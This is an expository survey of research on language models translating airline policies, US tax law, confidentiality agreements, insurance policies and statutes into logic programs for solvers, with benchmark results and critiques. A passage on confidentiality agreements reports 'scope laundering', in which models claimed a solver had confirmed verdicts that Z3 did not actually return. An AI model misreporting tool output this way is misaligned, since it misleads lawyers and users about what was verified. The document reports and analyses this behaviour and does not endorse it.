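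The best evidence for ARc comes from tests in which a language model revised unapproved answers. When the model used ARc's feedback to revise answers about six companies' policies, the share rated Valid rose from 10.8 to 43.9 percent in three rounds. ARc itself rated the answers, so these figures don't show that the new ones were correct. But the main test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to one of them, while three language-model judgments combined approved answers to nine and a single judgment approved answers to all 14. A chatbot that keeps rewriting an unsupported answer will often get another language model to approve it, but ARc seems much less likely to do so.

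### Computing the answer with default rules

Instead of checking a chatbot's answer, a system can have the solver produce the answer. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) do this in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, using answer set programming, a relative of Prolog that handles exceptions more naturally than ARc's rules do. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy once. For each question, a smaller language model fills in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver called Clingo works out the answer.

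In this style, the rules for the denied passenger might look like this, where ":-" means "if":

```
exception :- denied_boarding.
refund    :- exception.
no_refund :- flight_operated, not traveled, not exception.
```

As in Prolog, the solver treats anything it can't derive as false. For a passenger who was denied boarding, it can derive an exception, so the last rule doesn't apply and there is no conflict. Adding another exception takes only one more line and leaves the general rule unchanged. The translator still has to recognize the later passage as an exception. Nair and colleagues give Claude the whole policy at once and instruct it to encode every exception, but they acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

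The same convention causes trouble when a question leaves out facts. If a passenger writes only "My flight operated and I didn't travel", the rules above yield no refund, even if the airline had denied them boarding. With its corrected rules, ARc would return Satisfiable and point to the missing information. Nair and colleagues suggest asking the user for any missing key facts.

One test of the method used airline baggage fees, where the task is to calculate the total cost of tickets and checked bags. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B extracted the facts, all 300 totals were exactly right. The same model got 38 percent right when it read the policy and answered directly. Using the method instead of answering directly raised two other large open models from 1 percent to 94 and 97 percent, and the small Granite 4.1 8B from 1 to 61 percent. The comparison favors the method, because the models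 that answered directly used an average of only 63 tokens (word fragments) per response, which left little room to show any arithmetic.

The team also had a language model reword every question in six ways, for example by adding distractions or an angry tone. GPT-OSS's results fell only from 100 to 98 percent with the solver, but from 38 to 27 percent when it answered directly. The small drop with the solver is expected, since rewording can affect only the extraction of facts in that setup.

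Extraction sometimes fails, especially with the smallest model. Granite recorded a trip from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic American route, and the solver, working correctly from that input, applied the wrong fees and returned $2,249 instead of $2,314. The solver made no consistent difference in another test, where the task was to decide whether messages were safe under a workplace policy. The policy's rules are simple, and the hard part is judging what a message means. One message was a reminder that vaping before meetings is forbidden, and Granite classified it as a violation of that rule.

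Even with completely correct facts, 94 of the 300 baggage questions had two or three possible answers, because the policy didn't specify which of a passenger's bags travels free. Nair and colleagues had the solver choose the cheapest option. This reading is generous to the passenger, and an airline might prefer another.

Income tax was much harder. The method got 31 percent of the cases right, compared with 10 percent at best for direct answers. The score was the same with all four models, from the smallest to the largest, both overall and at each level of difficulty, falling from 58 percent on the easiest cases to 28 and then 7 percent. Four such different models are unlikely to make equally many mistakes in reading the facts, so most of the errors probably come from Claude's translation of the tax rules and the code that connects it to the facts, which all four shared.

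## Calculating United States income tax with logic programs

In the income-tax test at the end of the previous section, it was hard to tell which errors came from the translated rules and which from the translated facts. Researchers can separate these errors with the SARA dataset, which includes hand-written Prolog translations of both. They can give a language model the correct rules and see how often the answer is still wrong.

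### Nine sections of the tax code

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, a dataset based on nine sections of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax law. The sections cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, exemptions and deductions, and the unemployment tax that employers pay. The researchers cut highly specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made the remaining text refer only to the nine sections. SARA's answers therefore aren't anyone's real tax bill, but the text still has the exceptions, cross-references and date-dependent rules that make the real law hard to apply.

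The dataset has 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the question is whether a claim about the law is true of the people in the case. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes. The researchers made these 100 by combining pairs of the earlier cases and removing contradictions by hand. The tax owed ranges from zero to $2,242,833, with a median of about $17,400.

In one of the yes/no cases, Alice, born on March 2, 1950, earned $33,200 in 2017. On February 3 of that year, Alice married Bob, born on March 3, 1955. The claim is that section 63(f)(1)(A), which gives taxpayers aged 65 or over an extra deduction, applies to Alice in 2017. In slightly simplified notation, the translation is

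```
Facts:   payment_(p).    patient_(p, alice).   amount_(p, 33200).
                         start_(p, "2017-12-31").
         birth_(b1).     agent_(b1, alice).    start_(b1, "1950-03-02").
         birth_(b2).     agent_(b2, bob).      start_(b2, "1955-03-03").
         marriage_(m).   agent_(m, alice).     agent_(m, bob).
                         start_(m, "2017-02-03").

Query:   s63_f_1_A(alice, 2017)
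```

Each event has a label, such as b1 for Alice's birth, and separate facts give the people involved, the date and any amount. Prolog looks up the rule for the subsection, computes that Alice was 67 at the end of 2017, and returns yes. For the cases about amounts, the query is tax(alice, 2017, Amount), and Prolog computes Amount. Prolog returns the expected answer to every case with the handwritten rules and facts.

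### Translating everything or only the facts

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared three methods on the 100 cases about amounts. In the direct method, the model reads the nine sections and the case and calculates the tax itself. In the whole-program method, the model translates both the sections and the case into a Prolog program, which calculates the tax. If the program crashes, takes more than ten seconds or doesn't print an amount, the system gives no answer.

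In the expert-rules method, the model translates only the facts of the case, and Prolog combines them with the handwritten rules. The model also sees handwritten translations of the five most similar cases. For all three methods, an answer counts as correct only if it is right to the dollar. The table gives the number of correct, wrong and refused cases out of 100:

| | Direct | Whole program | Expert rules |
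|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Writing the whole program helped o3 a lot, but the other four models got fewer cases right than when they answered directly. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes when it wrote programs, mainly because it answered fewer questions. Its programs gave 66 answers, of which 80 percent were correct, compared with 76 percent of its direct answers.

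Expert rules helped every model except DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, even slightly outperformed GPT-5. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may interfere with the simpler task of imitating example translations.

The five examples give the model a lot of help, though, because these SARA cases were made by combining earlier ones. An example may therefore share whole sentences with the case the model has to translate, and a real taxpayer's description would seldom match so closely. Assuming that expert-written rules are available is more realistic, because many governments and makers of tax software already maintain tax rules as programs.

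### What a wrong answer costs

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what such a system would cost a company that paid for its mistakes. For each case, the cost is

```
answer − correct tax              if the answer is too high
0.2 × (correct tax − answer)      if the answer is too low by more than $5,000
                                  and by more than 10% of the correct tax
$270                              if the system refuses to answer
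$0                                otherwise
```

The 20 percent is the legal penalty for a substantial understatement of income tax. The $270 is what the average American spends on filing a tax return, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A system that refuses every case therefore costs $270 per case.

Suppose the correct tax is $60,000:

| The system's answer | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
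| $61,000 | $1,000 too high | $1,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 too low, above both limits | $2,000 |
| $54,500 | $5,500 too low, but less than 10% of the tax | $0 |
| Refusal | none | $270 |

By this measure, GPT-5 cost less when it wrote the whole program, averaging $122.72 per case, than when it answered directly, averaging $299.11, although it got 23 more cases right by answering directly. When it wrote the program, its 34 refusals cost $9,180 in total and its 13 wrong answers cost about $3,100. Its 24 wrong direct answers cost about $29,900. Answering directly therefore cost slightly more than refusing every case at $270 each, although a few large errors could account for the difference.

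A system can also decide when to refuse without a solver, by asking the same model twice and refusing unless the two answers agree. This is a simpler version of ARc's method, which compares translations from three models. With DeepSeek-R1, requiring two matching direct answers lowered the average cost from $304.29 to $94.20, compared with $249.64 for R1's Prolog programs.

The same check can be added to the expert-rules method. Splitting the average costs into refusals and wrong answers shows when it pays off:

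| With expert rules | Correct / wrong / refused | Cost of refusals | Cost of wrong answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 86 / 9 / 5 | $13.50 | $2.28 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, two matching attempts | 84 / 6 / 10 | $27.00 | $2.28 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, one attempt | 87 / 8 / 5 | $13.50 | $234.49 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, two matching attempts | 81 / 5 / 14 | $37.80 | $2.28 | $40.08 |

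GPT-5 had the best result in the study, at $15.78. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to the system that requires two matching attempts, but the results table lists $29.28 for that system. For GPT-5, the check removed three wrong answers but did not lower the cost of errors, so it only added refusals. For GPT-4.1, the check removed errors that had cost more than $23,000 in total. GPT-4.1 had the most correct answers of any system in the study, but with a single attempt it cost almost 16 times as much as GPT-5.

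Only one combination answered some cases and made no mistakes. It accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1 reached the same amount directly and with the expert rules, which happened in 47 cases. Its 53 refusals brought the average cost to $143.10, so the formula ranks it far below a system with nine wrong answers. Someone who would penalize wrong answers much more heavily than the formula might still prefer it, although 47 correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 6 percent.

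The formula omits the pay of the experts who write the rules and example translations that the cheapest systems depend on. The $270 doesn't include the 13 hours that the same IRS estimate gives for an average return. The formula counts every large understatement as caught by the IRS and every overpayment as lost, though taxpayers can often recover overpayments. It also leaves out interest, stress and the separate penalty for negligence. Jurayj and colleagues assume that using an AI system for one's taxes isn't negligent in itself.

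The formula also favors answers that are too low. A system could subtract $5,000 from every correct answer without penalty. The paper's claim that the best system would save the average American more than 90 percent of filing costs is speculative, because SARA's taxpayers are invented and one of them owes over $2 million.

### Wrong facts with correct rules

With expert rules, 9 of GPT-5's 95 answers were still wrong. The rules were correct, so the errors must have come from what GPT-5 supplied, mainly the facts.

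*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of SARA's longer cases, which shows how easily such errors can happen. Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016. In 2017, Alice had a gross income of $236,422, maintained the home where she and their son lived, and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. She owes about $67,040 in income tax and about $1,804 in unemployment tax (6 percent of the wages), for a total of $68,844.

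If a model overlooks one of the six workers, the total is about $301 too low, an error to which the cost formula assigns no cost. If it omits that the son lives with Alice, the rules no longer classify her as a surviving spouse, and Prolog uses different tax rates. In both cases the program runs normally and returns an exact amount, so nothing triggers a refusal. A second attempt could expose the missing worker, unless the model repeats the mistake.

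The model also has to follow the conventions of the handwritten rules, which it could break even if it understood the English perfectly. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these conventions in its instructions to the models. For the event son_, the child is the "agent" and the parent the "patient", but for father_ it is the other way around. A person's home is the "patient" of a residence, not its "location". If the text mentions that Alice takes the standard deduction, the correct translation omits this because the rules already assume it.

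Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*, measured how much such errors matter by training small language models to extract SARA's facts. With the handwritten rules, the best model's facts led to an acceptable tax amount in 60 percent of 20 test cases, compared with 90 percent for handwritten facts. A single omission could ruin an answer. For instance, finding an income but not its amount was about as bad as missing the income entirely.

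These errors are harder to detect with yes/no questions. In another test, Holzenberger and Van Durme gave Prolog only the legal conclusions that some cases state outright, such as a person's taxable income, and no extracted facts. Prolog still answered 71 percent of the yes/no questions correctly. Its default answer is "no", which is right for half of them.

This default had even hidden a mistake in SARA. In one case, the expected answer was that Bob is not Alice's dependent, although he met the criteria. The handwritten Prolog program gave the same answer because it applied an exception when some information about Alice was missing. Its answer was therefore marked correct, although the expected answer was probably wrong. The researchers later reworded the case.

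### Newer models and memorized cases

SARA has been public since 2020, so the training data of newer models may include its cases and answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a quiz. Each question offered the original wording of a case, three versions with a few words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these". A model that was not trained on SARA should have trouble identifying the original wording.

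Models tend to prefer some answer positions, so the researchers first ran the quiz with four reworded versions and no original. They then put the original in positions that the model seldom chose. Their measure of contamination, meaning the presence of test material in the training data, is

```
contamination = (p − e) / (1 − e)
```

where p is how often the model picks the original, and e is how often it picked the same position when the original wasn't there. If p is 70 percent and e is 10 percent, the contamination is 60/90, or 67 percent. The estimates ranged from 25–29 percent for GPT-4o to 91–92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. They could be somewhat too high, because the original may simply sound more natural than a version with synonyms.

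Recognizing a case doesn't prove that the model relies on memory to answer it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore changed the dollar amounts in the cases by up to 30 percent, changed numbers in the rules, or did both, and calculated the new answers with Prolog. The table gives the percentage of correct amounts for the original cases and for those with both changes:

| | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Expert rules, original | Expert rules, changed |
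|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 32 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 54 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 66 | 83 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |

The solver hardly helped GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the original cases, but it added 8 to 30 points for the five newer models on the changed ones. So models from around the end of 2025 still gained from the solver when they had to calculate a tax, and results on the original cases make that gain look too small.

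Some of the differences should be interpreted with caution. With the solver, the score of o4-mini, a smaller model, fell from 85 to 69 percent when only the rules changed, even though the cases, and therefore the correct facts, stayed the same. The models' translations may vary from one run to the next. Faulty memory of the old tax amounts can't explain the drop, because Prolog did the calculation. The test also slightly favors the solver. Its correct answers come from the handwritten Prolog rules, so if those rules differ anywhere from the English text, a model that follows the English is marked wrong.

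On yes/no questions that involve no calculation, such as whether someone is a dependent, the newer models did worse with the solver than without it. Gemini 3 Pro got 92 percent right when answering directly and 80 percent when using the solver with expert rules. Missing facts may explain many of the errors with the solver, since they can lead Prolog to answer "no" where a model reading the text would correctly answer "yes".

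New test cases are another remedy for contamination. *OpenExempt*, by Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, generates them and their solutions on demand from expert-written formal versions of bankruptcy statutes.

### Without expert rules

*DeonticBench* tests how language models perform when nobody has translated the law into logic in advance. Its 6,232 tasks include all of SARA, as well as questions on airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. For each task, a model either answers directly or writes a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts.

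On 35 hard tax cases from SARA, writing a program instead of answering directly raised o3's score from 34 to 44 percent and GPT-5.1's from 16 to 44 percent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41 to 22 percent. The margins of error are about 15 points either way. The choice of cases also puts program writing at a disadvantage, because a case could count as hard only if at least one of six earlier attempts to write a Prolog program for it had failed. Failures at answering directly didn't count.

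On some of these cases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every attempt to write a program. When the models had to translate both the rules and the facts without example programs to imitate, 52 percent of the errors were wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, and 35 percent were wrong rules. The rest were mistakes in arithmetic or thresholds.

The benchmark also includes a reference program for every task. A model wrote these programs, and the researchers kept those that ran without problems and gave the expected answer. People checked only a sample. One question is whether municipal courts in Michigan are the first to hear eviction cases, and the expected answer is yes. The statute limits this to districts without an operating district court. The published excerpt of the program omits this limit and infers that municipal courts hear these cases because the law gives them jurisdiction.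 It gives the expected answer, but it would give the same answer for a district with an operating district court.

A model can also get help with arithmetic without using formal logic. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models the statute as a searchable file and let them run Python. On the hard tax cases, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54 percent. Smaller models often did worse with these tools than without them, partly because many ran out of time, but the large open model Qwen3.5-397B reached 77 percent, the highest score in the test.

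These scores are higher than those of the Prolog programs in *DeonticBench*, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.1's score for direct answers was 16 percent in one and 54 percent in the other. Still, part of the solver's advantage on tax amounts probably comes from exact arithmetic, which Python also provides. But a Python calculation doesn't have to include the legal rules behind its numbers. If an agent decides in its own reasoning that Alice is a surviving spouse and uses Python only to calculate the tax from the corresponding rates, a tax adviser can rerun the code to check the arithmetic but can't use it to check whether Alice qualifies.

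## Confidentiality agreements and assumptions the text leaves out

The SARA dataset uses nine sections of the tax code, trimmed so that they refer only to one another. People who write real contracts, however, leave out a good deal because they expect readers to know the business and the law. A checker can use those unstated assumptions only if somebody has put them into logic.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in confidentiality agreements, in which a company promises to keep another's information secret. They took existing judgments about what such agreements imply, relabeled them by the strict standard of logic, and tested how well five language models matched the new labels.

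### From careful reading to strict entailment

The original labels come from *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset of 607 agreements. For each agreement, annotators marked the same 17 statements as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. One of the statements is that the recipient may share some of the information with its employees.

Wang and colleagues replaced this judgment with the satisfiability test, so a statement counts as entailed only if the clause leaves no way for it to be false. A statement that the clause settles neither way is undetermined (their word is "neutral"). Here are three of their examples, slightly shortened:

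| Clause | Statement | Strict label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the agreement grants the Recipient any right with respect to the information. | The agreement does not grant the Receiving Party any right to the information. | entailed |
| On request, the Recipient must return all tangible information and copies, and confirm the destruction of everything held electronically. | The Receiving Party may keep some of the information after the return or destruction. | contradicted |
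| The Recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. | The Receiving Party may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. | undetermined |

The clause in the third example doesn't guarantee that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though most readers would assume that it does. If the two companies settled the purpose over the phone, the clause permits a use that the agreement never mentions.

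Under the strict standard, 71 labels moved from entailed to undetermined and 18 from contradicted to undetermined. Only 20 changed in any other way. The paper's text gives the number of relabeled examples as 400, but the totals in its table add up to 500. The larger number fits better with two figures the paper reports later: 610 examples after additions and a 48 percent share for the most common label. If 500 is right, the original annotators had marked 210 statements as entailed, and about a third of these became undetermined.

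Some of the missing premises are probably stated elsewhere in the contract. Koreeda and Manning's annotators read whole agreements, whereas the strict labels apply to single clauses. The purpose of the disclosure, for example, may well be stated on the first page. In a sample of ContractNLI, the evidence for 28 percent of the entailed or contradicted statements was spread over separate passages. An agreement might grant access only to "Representatives" and specify only in its definitions that the term includes outside advisers.

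According to Koreeda and Manning, a computational linguist made the original labels with help from two crowd workers, and paralegals reviewed only the 17 statements. The 71 changes therefore also don't measure how far formal logic differs from lawyers' judgments. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, a companion proposal by Wang and Gilpin (2026), instead attributes the labels to "legally trained annotators".

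The strict standard was hard to apply. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.627, implying that chance alone would have produced about 49 percent agreement. Most disagreements were over whether a statement was entailed or undetermined.

Even the strict labels depend on assumptions that seemed too obvious to count, because the line between what a word means and what a reader assumes is blurry. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues consider it undetermined whether this includes information conveyed by speech, though speaking is surely a way of disclosing something. Yet the first example in the table is entailed only if the Recipient and the Receiving Party are the same company, which is also an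 assumption. Their guidelines also treat "must disclose" as entailing "may disclose". That is sensible, but a solver that receives "must" and "may" as two unrelated symbols won't draw this conclusion unless someone adds a rule.

### Letting the model or Z3 decide

For some of the undetermined examples, the team added a slightly altered statement that the clause does settle. In the example about speech, the new statement is that confidential information may include *recorded* information. The additions brought the total to 610.

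In the plain method, a model read the annotation guidelines, the clause and the statement, and chose a label. In the other two methods, it first translated the clause and the statement into logic. Then either the model gave the verdict itself, after an instruction to run the solver on the formulas, or the researchers ran the model's Z3 program and took the verdict from that. The first three columns give the percentage of correct labels:

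| | Plain | Model judges the formulas | Z3 decides | Unusable Z3 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7% |

Answering "undetermined" every time would score 48 percent. Judging the formulas helped Claude a great deal and two other models a little, while the remaining two did slightly better with the plain method. The longer instructions don't explain Claude's gain, because Claude scored only 53.2 percent when it received them but had to choose a label directly.

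The methods also made different mistakes. With the plain method, Claude labeled 20.3 percent of all examples entailed when they were undetermined, and 2.5 percent undetermined when they were entailed. With Z3, the figures were 3.9 and 5.4 percent. For GPT-OSS, Z3 cut false "entailed" labels from 17.4 to 8.2 percent but raised false "undetermined" labels from 6.5 to 18.1 percent. The models rarely confused entailed with contradicted under any method. So with the plain method the models tended to assume things the text left out, while with Z3 they more often labeled a question undetermined when the clause settled it.

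Claude may not have judged its formulas better than Z3 did. The reported accuracy of 74.5 percent for Claude with Z3 means that 25.5 percent of the verdicts were wrong, but the paper's breakdown of these mistakes adds up to only 12 percent. If the breakdown is right, Z3 was correct in 88 percent of cases and had the best result in the study. Wang and colleagues also had to correct some programs by hand, and for this reason they call the solver results "indicative rather than conclusive" in the version of the paper on the first author's website.

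### Reported verdicts that Z3 did not return

When the models judged the formulas themselves, they often presented a verdict as the solver's, but Z3 returned a different one when the researchers ran it. Typically the model reported "entailed" or "contradicted" and Z3 returned "undetermined". Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding the unusable inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent.

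These rates count only disagreements, so they leave out cases where a model skipped the solver but guessed its verdict correctly. The models may therefore have skipped it more often than the rates show. But if they couldn't run programs, the instruction made it likely that they would make up a result.

Many of the made-up verdicts were correct. Qwen matched the strict labels far more often than Z3 did with Qwen's formulas. But a lawyer who hears that a solver confirmed a conclusion will think it follows from the formulas, and someone who reruns the check will get a different answer. Ordinary software can easily prevent this by running the solver and passing on its output, as in Amazon's ARc, so that no language model has to report the result.

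The models also missed constraints in their own formulas. In 0.7 percent of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4 percent for Claude, Z3 correctly found that the formulas entailed or contradicted a statement, but the model did not. Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to miss general rules expressed through "there is". For example, "it is not true that there is a copy the recipient may keep" applies to every copy, though it looks like a statement about a single copy.

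The third failure was faulty solver code. A model might define a property for documents and then apply it to a company, and Llama often mixed two programming languages. Each model had three chances to repair its program after seeing the error message. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, but more than a quarter of Llama's remained unusable. These mistakes at least tend to be visible, because the program crashes or the premises contradict one another.

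An invented premise is harder to notice. The translation prompt told the models to write assumptions from the legal context as formulas, although the strict labels allow none. In one example, the clause requires each party to return all materials on request, and the statement to check was that the recipient may keep some information afterward. The clause contains none of the permissions or "survival" provisions (which keep obligations in force after a contract ends) that the translation added. Z3 reasons from such additions as if they were part of the contract. This may partly explain why Z3, using Qwen's formulas, labeled 12.6 percent of all examples entailed when they were undetermined.

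### Asking a lawyer about the missing premise

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the strict labels, which isn't necessarily what a client needs. For example, lawyers normally read a contractual obligation as excluding illegal acts, even if the contract doesn't mention them. A solver without that premise will return "undetermined" where a lawyer would answer at once. A plain model will probably answer as the lawyer would, but it may just as readily add a premise that no lawyer would accept, and its one-word verdict doesn't show whether it has.

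Wang and Gilpin propose to write the missing premises down and have a lawyer approve them. When a statement is undetermined, the system looks for the smallest set of extra premises that would settle it. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, this might look as follows, with d for the purpose for which the owner disclosed the information:

```
Clause:     for every use u, if Allowed(u) then Purpose(u) = d
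Statement:  for every use u, if Allowed(u) then Stated(Purpose(u))
Missing:    Stated(d)
```

The lawyer then only has to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The contract entails the statement if it does and leaves the matter open if it doesn't. Wang and Gilpin also suggest treating a large set of premises as a warning, since a conclusion that needs many complicated premises probably involves a difficult question of interpretation.

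This seems like a good use of a lawyer's time, but the solver can't find the right question on its own. Adding the statement itself as a premise would always be enough to prove it, but asking the lawyer about that premise would be useless. A person or, more likely, a language model has to propose sensible candidates, and the lawyer will see only those. A "no" to one premise doesn't rule out the conclusion, because a different premise that nobody proposed might support it. If two annotators with written guidelines disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, two lawyers may well disagree about what a contract takes for granted.

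Wang and Gilpin report no trial with lawyers. The closest evidence is from *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), which checks a language model's reasoning step by step. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the system has a model supply a premise from the source text or from common sense. To get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", it adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

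On yes/no questions from SARA, letting the system add premises raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed the check from 0.6 to 15.2 percent, though about 85 percent still failed. Of the answers that passed, 87 percent were correct, compared with 80 percent of all answers. A second language model rated 83.9 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable and 77 percent necessary. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that the premises are true. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably propose better premises.

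People may also choose premises for the result they give. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that translates financial law and the facts of regulatory cases into constraints for a solver. The expected verdict in these cases is a violation, and if the solver finds none, the system rewrites the constraints until it does. That can repair a bad translation when the right verdict is known. But a lawyer could similarly approve assumptions one by one until the solver's result supports the reading of a contract they want. The written list of assumptions would at least let the other side see what the conclusion depends on.

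### Nine insurance claims

The hardest cases in an earlier study of insurance also depended on unstated premises. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models a simplified policy that pays a cash benefit for a hospital stay and asked them to accept or reject nine claims.

In one claim, a man ends up in the hospital after punching himself in the face to impress his friends. The policy covers only "sickness or accidental injury", and the expected answer is that it doesn't pay. That answer assumes the injury was not accidental, though one could argue that he meant to throw the punch but not to get hurt. In another claim, a boy bites his father, a serving police officer, on the ankle. The policy excludes injuries arising from police service, and the expected answer is that it pays, assuming the bite had nothing to do with the father's job. Both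 claims would probably be undetermined by Wang and colleagues' strict standard, but under Kant and colleagues' answer key, a model gets credit for supplying the missing premise.

The models first answered directly. Then they translated the policy and the claims into Prolog without help. In a third test, four models translated the policy with guidance from an expert, who specified which facts every claim would contain. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the three model families that took part in all three tests:

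| | Direct | Prolog, unguided | Prolog, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two tests) | 88 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 60 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 63 | 73 |

The other four models in the first two tests also did worse with unguided Prolog, dropping from 78 percent to between 41 and 73 percent. Some of their mistakes did not involve unstated premises. DeepSeek-R1's programs sometimes required several exclusions to apply at once, so that the policy would exclude a firefighter only if he was also at least 80. Many programs didn't run, so the researchers had to work out by hand what the code implied.

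The perfect scores with guidance are less impressive than they look, because there were only nine claims, and in the guided test these were already in Prolog, so the models had to translate only the policy. The guidance may also have settled some of the unstated premises. If every claim must list the reason for the hospital stay, whoever fills in that fact for the man who punched himself has to decide whether it was an accident. The expert's vocabulary then makes a person settle the premise, much as the lawyer's approval does in Wang and Gilpin's proposal, but before anyone asks a question.

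Even with guidance, the models made mistakes on a longer policy. Kant and colleagues had them translate two sections on fertility treatment from Stanford's student health plan, with access to rules that experts had already written for the rest of the plan. OpenAI's o1 reached 95 and 87 percent on the test claims, while GPT-4o reached 56 and 37 percent. One passage requires women aged 39 or over to have had a hormone test within the past six months. Before age 40, only the latest test has to show a hormone level below a set limit, but from 40 on, all earlier tests do too. GPT-4o's first program included the change at 40 but left out the requirement at 39, although the policy states both.

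## Encoding the GDPR and other laws with open-ended terms

Legislators leave some questions open so that officials and courts can settle them case by case. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids organizations to process data about people's health, but one of its exceptions allows processing that is "necessary" for occupational medicine. A translator has to represent a ban that organizations can break and an exception that overrides it, without settling in advance what counts as "necessary."

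A word in a law is *open-ended*, or has open texture, when it's unclear whether it covers some cases. The standard example is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's, from 1961, of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

Researchers published a Prolog version of the British Nationality Act in 1986, and much of the Act suited the language well. For example, a child born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if at least one parent is a citizen or settled there at the time. But applicants for naturalization must also be "of good character", which the Act doesn't define. Encoding laws by hand is slow, too. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports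 that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day.

### One tax rule in ordinary logic and in Catala

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home keep part of the profit tax-free. The cap is $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. A translator who takes each paragraph at its word gets this:

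```
Rule 1:  for every sale s, Cap(s) = 250,000
Rule 2:  for every sale s, if QualifyingCouple(s) then Cap(s) = 500,000
Fact:    QualifyingCouple(sale1)
```

The cap for this sale would have to equal both amounts, so the premises contradict each other, as ARc's rules for denied airline passengers did. Writing the exception into Rule 1 would also fix this, but the general rule would then no longer match the paragraph it encodes, and someone would have to change it again for every further exception.

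Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed a programming language that avoids this. The general rule stays as it is, and the translator marks the later one as an exception:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
    under condition paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

Catala uses a form of *default logic*, in which a rule holds unless an exception applies. It evaluates the exceptions first:

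| Exceptions that apply | Condition of the general rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | true or false | the exception's value |
| none | true | the general rule's value |
| none | false | empty (the rules give no answer) |
| two or more | true or false | conflict error |

For a qualifying couple, one exception applies and the cap is $500,000. For other sellers, no exception applies, so the general rule, which has no condition of its own, sets the cap at $250,000. The program never concludes that a qualifying couple's cap is $250,000, so the two rules don't contradict each other. But this means Catala lacks a property of ordinary logic, in which a new fact can never undo a conclusion. In Catala, the $250,000 cap no longer follows once we learn that the seller belongs to a qualifying couple.

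If the translator leaves out the word "exception", Catala accepts the program but stops with an error when it processes a qualifying couple, because two definitions apply and neither has priority. This error is still safer than a contradiction, from which any answer follows.

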